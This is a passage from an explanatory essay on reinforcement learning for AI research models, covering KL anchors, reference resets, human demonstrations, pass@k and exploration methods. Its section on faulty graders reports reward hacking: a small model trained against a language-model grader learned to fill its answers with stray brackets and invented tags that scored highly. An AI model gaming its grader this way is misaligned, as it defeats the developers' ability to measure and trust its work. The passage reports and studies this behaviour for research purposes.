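At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each proof took two to three days. Another system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. The automatic translator that supplied its training problems was weakest in combinatorics, getting 33.3% of sample problems right compared with 81.3% in algebra, so the training loop may have had poorer material to learn from.

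The part of AlphaProof most relevant to research judgment is how it chose what to work on. It gave higher priority to statements it had rarely tried or sometimes solved, and lower priority to those it always or never solved. This rule, which Hubert and colleagues wrote by hand, selects problems of the right difficulty for practice, not theorems worth knowing. They call teaching an AI mathematical taste "a fascinating open research question".

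### Resetting the reference

A developer can move the anchor without any search. Training runs for a while with a KL penalty, the current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where this leads. If the first round reaches its best policy,

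π₁(a) ∝ p(a) exp( r(a)/β ).

With π₁ as the reference, the second round multiplies by the same factor again:

π₂(a) ∝ π₁(a) exp( r(a)/β ) ∝ p(a) exp( 2r(a)/β ).

After m rounds the exponent is m·r(a)/β, so the policy is the same as after a single round at strength β/m. In the three-direction example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, one round at β = 1 raises the probability of C from 0.01 to 0.12, a second raises it to 0.59 and a third to 0.93. Two rounds give the same result as one round at β = 0.5.

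Resets make the penalty a poor measure of how far the policy has moved overall. In that example, the policy moves 0.30 nats from its reference in the first round and 0.67 in the second, but ends up 2.21 nats from the original expert prior. A developer who watches only the current penalty would miss most of that movement.

Resetting the reference model turns the old posterior into the new prior, which is correct only if each round brings new evidence. A laboratory would be updating properly if it reset the reference model after each batch of completed projects, but resetting it every few hundred training steps with a frozen reward model would only lower β.

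Algebraically, a moving reference therefore has no advantage over a weaker fixed one, but Ackermann and colleagues found one in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The larger model labelled the data for a smaller reward model, which supplied the training rewards, and it also scored the final summaries. This let them measure the true reward as well as the one the policy was trained on.

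Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with a range of fixed values of β on a model with a billion parameters. Resets gave a higher true reward than any fixed β at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. In one pair of runs, β was 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, so the two should have matched after five rounds. Their final training rewards were similar, but the true reward was much higher with resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and dividing β by the round number, which did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

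Their explanation is that a reward model's errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer produces a large jump in score. For example, an idea's score might leap when it claims state-of-the-art results. At the start of each round, the gradient spikes and the policy improves quickly. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate. The reset then holds the policy near that region, which a decaying β doesn't do.

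They supported this explanation by penalising large gradients directly, with no KL term. On a second task, which tested how well models follow general instructions, this method beat both a fixed penalty and resets at all three model sizes. However, their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, and text is made of discrete tokens.

Resets also beat a fixed penalty much less consistently on the second task. The figures are the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer, with β tuned for both methods.

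| Task and judge | Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, larger reward model | Pythia, 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| | Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| | Qwen 2.5, 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

Resets also need many more training steps. They look promising where the reward model is the weak point, but a well-chosen fixed β can work equally well.

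Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use a moving reference for a different reason. They wanted models to solve maths problems with less text, so they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a number slightly below one for every token of reasoning. A policy that changes too fast under this reward can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. To prevent this, they penalised divergence from a reference that they regularly reset to the current policy. On one set of school problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers became 22% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The comparison run used the same moving reference, so the result shows the effect of discounting the reward, not of the resets.

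A fixed reference model limits how far a policy can move from the experts, while a moving one mainly limits how fast it moves. The choice depends on what the expert prior is for. If it only keeps early training stable, the developer can let it fade. If experts know things that the reward leaves out, such as whether a ceramic can be manufactured, resetting the reference gradually discards that knowledge.

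### What could stand in for search in research

Search works in Hex and Lean because looking ahead is fast and gives a better answer than the policy's first guess. A laboratory can't look ahead this way, but it can run a pilot. Suppose two-week tests on small cells pass 80% of the projects that would eventually succeed and 30% of those that would fail. The liquid electrolyte would then have a 40% chance of passing, the polymer 45% and the ceramic 60%.

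One round of imitating the pilot projects that pass moves the policy from 70%, 25% and 5% to 66%, 27% and 7%, a smaller step than full-length projects would produce. Each pilot round multiplies the ceramic's odds against the liquid electrolyte by 1.5, and each full round by 3. Three pilot rounds therefore raise the odds slightly more than one full round, and take six weeks instead of two years. Random errors in a check slow the loop but don't change its direction.

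Systematic errors in the test can lead the policy to settle on the wrong choice. Suppose polymer cells decay only after several hundred cycles, so the short test also passes two-thirds of the polymer projects that would fail. The polymer now passes about 70% of the time, more often than the ceramic. The policy chooses the polymer 79% of the time after five rounds and 95% after ten. It never chooses the ceramic more than 8% of the time, and average success stalls at around 31%. More rounds make this worse because the policy learns to imitate the previous round's mistake.

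Ackermann and colleagues measured how much a faulty grader can harm training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, which it initially solved 37.5% of the time. When a program checked the answers, training without a KL penalty raised accuracy to 72.9%. When a language model of the same size graded them, accuracy fell to 1.9%, even though the grader had the correct answers. Adding a KL penalty toward the starting policy raised accuracy to 55.5%. In a smaller model trained with the same kind of grader, the answers filled up with stray brackets and invented tags that earned high scores. These experiments used reinforcement learning, but expert iteration would copy the same answers, because it imitates whatever passes the check.

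Failures are also harder to learn from in research. AlphaProof could learn from a disproof because Lean had established that the statement was false, and it discarded attempts that ran out of time. Most failed research projects are more like the attempts that ran out of time. If a ceramic cell cracks, that shows one recipe didn't work, but another might still work.

The laboratory can correct its pilot results by finishing some of the projects that pass. In the example, 80% of the ceramic projects that passed would succeed, compared with 34% of the polymer ones and 40% of the liquid ones. Multiplying each pass rate by that share gives 0.48 for the ceramic, 0.24 for the polymer and 0.16 for the liquid electrolyte, which restores the true order. But those shares come only from full-length projects, so the laboratory still needs two-year experiments to know how far it can trust its two-week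 pilots.

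## Whether human demonstrations help or cap later learning

A laboratory that can finish only a few two-year projects has few results to learn from, so it has an obvious reason to start by imitating its experienced researchers. The case against this comes from Go. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and beat every earlier version of AlphaGo, all of which had trained on them. Some researchers concluded that human examples limit what a model can learn.

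The debate over human demonstrations, which are records of what people did, tends to treat four separate claims as one. Demonstrations might speed up later learning, let a model reach rewards it would otherwise never find, lower its final performance, or narrow the range of strategies it finds. The same demonstrations could do all four.

Suppose the battery laboratory's three directions are on a list of a thousand, and the other 997 never work. A policy that picks at random succeeds 0.11% of the time, so ten projects have a 99% chance of all failing. A policy that follows the expert prior of 70%, 25% and 5% succeeds 24.5% of the time, which lowers that chance to 6%. The experts underrate the ceramic, but their 5% is still fifty times its chance under random choice. If the prior instead gave the ceramic one chance in a million, the model would be a thousand times less likely to try it than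 if it picked at random.

### Go with and without human games

In the 2016 AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues used a network trained to imitate human players to narrow the search to plausible moves, which it did better than the reinforcement-trained network. A second network, trained on games the program had played against itself, judged the resulting positions. Starting from human examples didn't stop AlphaGo from finding a move people would hardly consider. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it played a 37th move that DeepMind estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000.

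DeepMind then dropped human games, partly for practical reasons. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. In the research paper, Silver and colleagues added that even reliable data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" compares a network that taught itself through self-play with one of the same design trained to predict human moves from an online Go server. The imitation-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. The imitation-trained network was still better at predicting moves in a set of professional games, at 54.3% against 49.0%. Imitation alone therefore did worse than learning from results, but the experiment didn't test whether a program that imitates first and then learns from results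 ends up worse than one that skips the imitation.

AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing whether human demonstrations cap later learning. It used the same type of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with imitation of human games. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games against itself, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 to Master's 4,858 and won 89 of their 100 games. The human start may not explain this gap, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and quick simulated playouts, and Zero used neither. Such design choices can easily make a difference of more than 327 points. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more.

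The self-taught AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. The larger version, which trained for longer, chose the professional's move 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smaller one. Much of what a model would have learned from human games was evidently sound. Silver and colleagues compare corner play only across AlphaGo Zero's own training, so their results don't establish whether a program that started with human games would have missed the new variations.

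The most relevant comparison for research judgment would be which network better predicts who wins a professional game. According to the paper's text, the network trained on human games predicts this better, but in the paper's table that network has the larger error, 0.207 against the other network's 0.177.

### Minecraft and StarCraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison that the Go research lacks by running the same reinforcement learning from several starting points. The OpenAI agent played the video game Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second. It had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than twenty. Collecting even one log while already facing a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions, which a policy that attacks at random half the time would manage about once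 in 10¹⁸ tries.

The demonstrations came mostly from online video, which doesn't record what the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play and collected 1,962 hours of video with their keys and mouse logged. They trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the labeled play. With imitation alone, the policy played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour while the paid players made 5.44.

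In the reinforcement stage, the agent earned a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe, over about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes.

| Starting policy | KL penalty toward it | Reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Almost zero | Never reliably collected logs |
| Imitation of online video | Yes | About 13 | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but never smelted iron |
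| The same, then imitation of early-game video | Yes | About 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same as the row above | No | Stalled after 100,000 episodes | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The random start failed even though the reward included human knowledge, a list of the items to collect and their order. This is very strong evidence that demonstrations can make a reward reachable.

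The last row concerns the anchor penalty. The imitation policy was trained on videos of people smelting iron, but it could use that skill only after mastering a long series of earlier steps. Baker and colleagues think that without the penalty, training on the early steps erased the later skills before they had earned any reward. An anchor can therefore preserve options that haven't yet proved useful. Research has many of these, since some directions produce results only after years of preliminary work.

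The agent also outperformed people on some tasks despite starting from human demonstrations. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people with the same goal. People still made a diamond pickaxe more often, at 12%. A policy's performance before reinforcement learning didn't reliably predict its performance afterward. Further training to imitate paid players building houses increased the number of crafting tables made 213-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for training on early-game video, yet in preliminary runs the early-game version gave better results after reinforcement learning.

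The strategy game StarCraft II, like Go, has a clear winner and allows self-play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, nevertheless used human games throughout the training of their program, AlphaStar. It started from an imitation policy, and a KL penalty kept it near that policy. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, which kept it trying approaches it might otherwise have abandoned. In tests on one map with one match-up, Vinyals and colleagues found that human data was critical to good performance. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. If anything, the human demonstrations widened the range of strategies it used.

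### Language models that skip the demonstrations

The best-known attempt to train a language model on results without demonstrations is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned only to continue text and trained it with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning, rewarding correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

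R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so Guo and colleagues first trained its successor, R1, to imitate a few thousand long worked solutions, many of them written by models and tidied by people. They then used reinforcement learning, followed by a larger round of imitation on selected model outputs and more reinforcement learning. The table gives their January 2025 results.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | Codeforces rating |
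|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 71.0 | 95.9 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 1,444 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |

R1 did better on everything except the science questions, where it was behind by about four out of 198, and its lead on AIME was less than three problems. There is no sign that the demonstrations capped later learning. But R1 also had much more training, so we can't tell from the table how much the worked solutions contributed.

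R1-Zero also started with more human knowledge than its name suggests. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas R1-Zero began with a model that had been trained on trillions of words, largely written by people, and already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. If every problem were equally hard, a group of sixteen answers would include at least one correct one 93% of the time, so GRPO would have had correct answers to reward from the beginning. In that respect R1-Zero resembles the Minecraft agent that started from online video. A research model that skips fine-tuning on expert choices would also start with some human judgment about what is worth doing, because its base model was trained on papers, reviews and textbooks.

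The benefit of good demonstrations is clearer in smaller models. Guo and colleagues ran over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% by imitating R1's solutions. Better reinforcement learning narrows this gap only slightly. DAPO, the GRPO variant, scored about 50% on AIME. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, notes that it beat the R1-Zero recipe with half the training steps, while a plain GRPO baseline collapsed.

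In *Vela*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a task closer to judgment. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict and explain what users of a social media platform would do next, given each user's history. For the demonstrations, a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each task, and they kept the best one if it beat the smaller model's average. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on the untrained model and on one that had first imitated 18,800 of these answers.

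On the main test, the untrained model scored 51.5, and reinforcement learning with up to 154,000 scored attempts raised this to 58.5. A model trained only to imitate 4,700 demonstrations scored slightly higher, at 59.2. Imitating 18,800 demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning raised the score to 66.2. On a second test, which asked for a summary of a user's interests, the untrained model scored 29.9 and the imitation model scored 37.6.

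The quality of the demonstrator mattered a great deal. In another run, the small model imitated its own best answers, selected in the same way. It scored 53.5 after 9,375 examples, whereas it had gained far more from half as many answers by the larger model. The small model could also surpass its demonstrator. The larger model scored 62.3, and the small model slightly exceeded that after imitating 75,000 of the larger model's answers, without reinforcement learning, presumably because it saw only selected answers.

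Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit. The larger model wrote the demonstrations, set the rewards and graded the free-form test answers, so a student may have earned some credit for copying its style. The reinforcement learning also ran with extended reasoning off and answers capped at 1,536 tokens, although Xiao and colleagues test their models with extended reasoning on. A longer run with reasoning might have closed some of the gap.

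No available model is far better at research than the experts, so none can serve as the teacher. Expert demonstrations can still help where a model is stuck, and Jiang and colleagues describe several methods that use them selectively. One gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on its own, and once in 100 if it starts from the expert's first two steps. Another method, ReLIFT, alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on the hardest questions. A third switches to demonstrations whenever the model's performance falls below a threshold. All three need existing solutions to learn from, which in research come mostly from finished projects.

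The evidence so far favours a small role for demonstrations in training models to forecast research results, since Mule and colleagues needed them only to keep their forecaster giving reasons.

### The argument that human data caps performance

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the general case against relying on human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They first argue that in mathematics, coding and science, the strongest models have already used most of the human data that could improve them, or soon will. If so, each further demonstration adds less, which is a reason to look for other data but doesn't make demonstrations harmful.

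They add that new theorems, technologies and breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. This is true of the finished discovery, but a model trained on human data may still assign some probability to each step that leads there. AlphaGo's 37th move had a prior probability of about one in 10,000, and the search chose it anyway because looking ahead showed that the move was good. Their argument is stronger for a research idea that is equally unlikely under the expert prior, since a laboratory has no comparable way to look ahead.

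Silver and Sutton also hold that imitation alone reaches competence in many tasks but probably can't reach superhuman performance across the important ones. The Go results support this, as do the Minecraft results, where imitation alone fell far short of the people it copied. But their argument allows a system to start from human data and then learn from experience. AlphaGo Master imitated people first and then won 60 games in a row against the best human players. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples of what experience can achieve, saw about 100,000 human proofs by their account before generating a hundred million more.

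Silver and Sutton also argue that if a model's reward is a person's score for an idea nobody has tried yet, the model can't learn to prefer ideas that the person undervalues. This would limit a model that had started from random weights just as much, so dropping the demonstrations wouldn't help. They propose basing rewards on what happens in the world instead.

Their point about inherited reasoning bears most directly on research. A model that learned to think from people a thousand years ago might have explained the physical world in theological terms, and one that learned three hundred years ago would have explained it in Newtonian terms. An assumption that everyone shares affects which experiments a model proposes, and so which results it can learn from. Demonstrations could therefore lower the model's final level of skill even with accurate rewards and no KL penalty, and a strong penalty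 would make this worse. AlphaGo Master, AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent don't rule this out, because each played enough to correct bad habits, at least where those habits lost it games or items.

### What Go has that research lacks

That correction depends on plentiful experience, a premise of the argument. Silver and colleagues list what AlphaGo Zero needed in place of human games, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. Each game also had to use very few resources. Some kinds of research come closer to these conditions than others.

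| Activity | Exact rules | Cheap trials | Unambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes, about 19 games a second in the first run | Yes |
| Proving theorems in Lean | Yes | Fairly, though hard proofs can take days | Yes for whether a proof is valid, no for whether it was worth finding |
| Small machine-learning experiments | The experiment is itself a program, so nobody has to simulate it | Minutes to days each | A benchmark score, which may miss what matters |
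| Battery materials | No, because simulations can't replace testing a cell | Weeks for a pilot, years for a full project | Fairly clear for cycle life, less so for overall usefulness |

A laboratory that ran a hundred two-week pilots at a time would complete 2,600 a year and need almost 1,900 years to match the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run.

Go has another advantage that is not on the list. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so one side won every game and the program could learn from the results even when its moves were random. Silver and colleagues note that their method applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A research project has no opponent of matching skill. If a beginner's projects all fail, the results give little indication of which was the least bad.

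Information theory gives a rough measure of how informative a result is. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information, and so does a game between equal players. With the list of a thousand battery directions, the result of a project chosen at random carries at most 0.012 bits, because such projects almost always fail. The result of a project drawn from the expert prior carries up to 0.80 bits, about 65 times as much. Expert choices therefore raise the success rate and also make each result more informative, which matters most where results are scarce.

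Comparing two research models, one that first imitated expert choices and one that didn't, could in principle show whether imitation limits the skill a model finally reaches. Both would need the same rewards and enough results for the slower starter to catch up. In Go, the self-taught player caught up in less than a day. Small machine-learning experiments might allow a fair test. With two-year battery projects, the laboratory would have to choose a starting point long before it could see which one produces the better model.

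## Exploring beyond what experts would try

A research model can learn only from the ideas it tries, whether or not it starts by imitating experts. Getting past an expert blind spot therefore depends partly on how the model searches for ideas to try.

### Rare ideas and missing ideas

An idea that experts overlook may have very low or zero probability under the expert prior, and the two cases need different remedies. Sampling more ideas, or sampling more randomly, will eventually turn up a rare one. But if the laboratory's policy covers only three directions, more sampling will never produce a fourth, so somebody has to add it.

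Language models almost never give an option exactly zero probability, so the difference between a rare idea and a missing one is a matter of degree. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that many correct answers are so improbable that no practical number of attempts would find them. An idea with a one-in-a-million chance will very likely appear if a developer draws ten million proposals, but a laboratory that can run only ten projects will almost certainly never try it.

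### How sampling acts as an anchor

An idea with probability p turns up at least once in n proposals with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the expert prior gives the ceramic a probability of 1%, it appears in 3.9% of groups of four proposals and 7.7% of groups of eight. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 299 proposals, or about three million if its probability is one in a million.

The ceramic is absent from 92% of GRPO groups of eight, and in those groups training rewards whichever of the other proposals did best. This keeps the model close to what it already proposes, even without a KL penalty (β = 0). A high enough reward for the ceramic can overcome a KL penalty, as the overtaking rule describes, but it has no effect when the ceramic isn't sampled, and a ceramic a hundred times more valuable would still be absent from 92% of groups.

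Repeated rounds help, since an idea with a 1% chance per sample appears in about one round in thirteen. But as training makes the polymer idea more likely, the ceramic idea can become less likely and take longer to appear. The problem is worse for long answers, because the chance of sampling a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

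One response is to start some attempts partway through the model's own work instead of an expert's. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) illustrates this with a tree of choices in which the model has a 3.2% chance of reaching one correct answer from the beginning and an 8% chance from a later branch point. Eight attempts from the beginning would find that answer 23% of the time, compared with 15% for two attempts from the branch point and 28% for four. Starting partway therefore helps only if the developer picks a few branch points and makes several attempts from each.

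### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's range?

Researchers disagree about how much sampling limits a model in practice. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k at large k gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, using maths, programming and visual problems whose answers a program could check. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In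 one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Some successes at large k could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest ones. The untrained model had reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 school maths problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The trained model did so on 23 of the 25 problems where its own successes were rarest.

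Efforts to loosen the limit had mixed results. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the untrained model still scored higher at large k. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. One would hope for the opposite from an anchor, but this was only one weak setting. Imitating a stronger model did widen the range, which fits the earlier evidence that good demonstrations can supply what a model lacks.

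*The Invisible Leash*, by Wu and colleagues, compares models on individual problems instead of averages. It focuses mainly on ProRL, a recipe that runs reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and periodic reference resets. ProRL's developers had reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to discredit it. They gave each model up to 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved, keeping 93% of the starting model's successes.

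Chance inflates both numbers, because a problem that a model solves on average once in 8,192 tries will go unsolved in 37% of runs of that length. But for two equally capable models, chance gains and losses should roughly cancel, so chance can't easily explain a ratio of more than three to one.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the direction depends on the task. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one of their results and two from Wu and colleagues. The models differ, so the before-and-after figures can be compared only within each row.

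| Puzzle | One attempt, before → after training | Many attempts, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring (Wu and colleagues) | 12 → 96 | 100 → 100 (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting legs (Wu and colleagues) | 4 → 28 | 40 → 30 (1,024 attempts) |
| BoxNet (Cheng and colleagues) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 (1,024 attempts) |

In the first row, training made the model reliable at something it could already do. In the second, it made the model more reliable, but the model could no longer solve some problems. The gain on BoxNet is real at this number of attempts, and Wu and colleagues also found that ProRL kept its lead there. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large gains tend to appear where the starting model rarely succeeds, which is also where ProRL's developers reported them.

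Two other replies attribute the problem to the training method. According to *BroRL* (2025), runs like ProRL level off because they sample too few attempts per problem, and sampling more got a stalled model learning again. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum that introduces harder problems gradually, so that groups in which every attempt fails are rare. Both remedies need many attempts that each take little time and compute.

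Part of the dispute is about how many attempts a model gets before a problem counts as unreachable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) splits the gain in pass@1 into parts, one of which comes from newly reachable problems, and it uses eight attempts to identify these. With eight attempts, a problem the untrained model solves 1% of the time will appear unreachable 92% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it will almost always count as reachable. The eight-attempt definition is the useful one for a laboratory that can run eight projects, and by that definition reinforcement learning on cheap problems could considerably extend the laboratory's range.

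Imitation widened the range of problems a model could solve more reliably than learning from results did. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same maths problems, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, with one attempt per problem, the reinforcement-trained copy solved 40.8% and the imitation copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement-trained copy solved 55.2%, the imitation copy 66.9% and the original model 63.2%.

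### Why good ideas disappear during training

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of these gains and losses. They assume that a model answers a problem by choosing a strategy from a fixed library and then carrying it out, and that several strategies may work for the same problem.

Suppose the expert prior is 70% liquid electrolyte, 25% polymer and 5% ceramic, but the liquid would always fail and the other two would always succeed. The policy gradient favours options the policy already tries often, so it raises the polymer's score by 0.175 and the ceramic's by only 0.035. This widens the gap between them, so the next update favours the polymer even more. Cheng and colleagues state that without a KL term the policy ends up using the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

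Their theorems concern the case in which β is positive but shrinks toward zero. The policy then keeps the original proportions among the strategies that survive, so the laboratory would end up with 83% polymer and 17% ceramic. In theory, then, training with a tiny penalty ends at a different policy than training with none, although a real run may stop long before reaching either. The lower pass@128 that Yue and colleagues got with a small β doesn't fully fit this theory, and the experiments described here don't show why.

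The theory also suggests a way around the sampling limit. Training on one problem changes a strategy's probability on other problems, depending on how similar they are. Suppose a strategy of reviving abandoned materials starts at 0.1% on battery problems, and training makes it fifty times more likely on some faster kind of experiment. The theory raises that factor of fifty to the power of the similarity between the two. If the similarity is one half, the strategy becomes about seven times more likely on batteries before rescaling, and its chance of appearing among eight proposals rises from 0.8% to 5.5%. Training on the faster experiments can also suppress a strategy that batteries need and those experiments don't, and it leaves strategies outside the library at zero probability.

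Evidence for the theory comes from Cheng and colleagues, who asked a model 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning and collected 16 answers to each question both times. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after training used an approach that had not appeared in the 16 answers from before. Some of those approaches may not be new, since an approach the model used 10% of the time before training would be missing from all 16 answers 19% of the time.

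### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to try unlikely options more often is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the policy's probabilities. At temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are rescaled to sum to one, so an option with zero probability stays at zero. With a prior of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, temperature 2 takes square roots (0.84, 0.54 and 0.10) and divides by their total, which gives 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07. The ceramic now has a 43% chance of appearing among eight proposals instead of 7.7%. If its prior were one in a million, it would become about 700 times likelier but would still appear in only 0.6% of such groups.

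Raising the temperature works when a model chooses from a list of directions, but a language model applies the temperature to each word fragment, and small errors accumulate. If each of 300 steps carries a 0.1% chance of a fragment that would spoil the proposal, 74% of proposals come out intact at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the chance rises to 3.1% per step, and fewer than one proposal in 10,000 comes out intact. Developers who rely on temperature alone for variety can therefore raise it only modestly.

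A model can also become more random in its choice of words while its conclusions become less varied. Wu and colleagues measured both as entropy. For ProRL, average entropy per fragment of text rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, while entropy across final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the untrained model's. It solved slightly more problems than before at large k, but still fewer than the untrained model.

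It makes more sense to add variety when the model chooses its approach. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) does this by having the model draft several methods one after another, so that each can differ from the earlier ones, before it writes out solutions. The paper reports greater diversity and higher success rates than independent sampling, and some recovery in models that had already collapsed. This seems the most natural way to add variety to research ideas, although the model can only draft approaches it is able to think of.

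### Rewarding novelty

The other common remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar ideas. Let ν(a) be a measure of how unfamiliar option a is, and c the size of the bonus. The best policy under a KL penalty becomes proportional to

p(a) exp( (r(a) + c ν(a))/β ) = [ p(a) exp( c ν(a)/β ) ] × exp( r(a)/β ).

The bracketed term takes the place of the prior, so adding a novelty bonus is equivalent to leaving the reward unchanged and tilting the expert prior toward unfamiliar options.

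If we measure an option's novelty by its surprise under the expert prior, ν(a) = −ln p(a), the bracket simplifies to p(a)^(1 − c/β). The table gives the tilted prior for different bonuses.

| Bonus c | Power of the prior | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| β/2 | 1/2 | 57% | 37% | 7% |
| β | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5β | −1/2 | 9% | 14% | 77% |

The second row is the same as temperature 2. At c = β the experts' preferences no longer affect the policy, and when c is larger the policy prefers what experts avoid. The bonus gives rare ideas more reinforcement, but only once the policy has proposed them, so it doesn't remove the sampling limit.

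Exploration takes more projects when there are more unfamiliar ideas to try. Suppose the last 1% of the prior is spread evenly over a hundred materials, of which one works. At c = β/2, before any results come in, the working material's share rises from 0.01% to 0.42%, and 42% of all projects go to unfamiliar materials. On average, the laboratory would run a hundred projects on unfamiliar materials for each one that used the working material.

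Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a blunter approach to exploration in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In their experiments at Anthropic, agents running on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to correct faults in small language models. In two extra runs, an agent could try a method only if another Claude model rated it above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it was.

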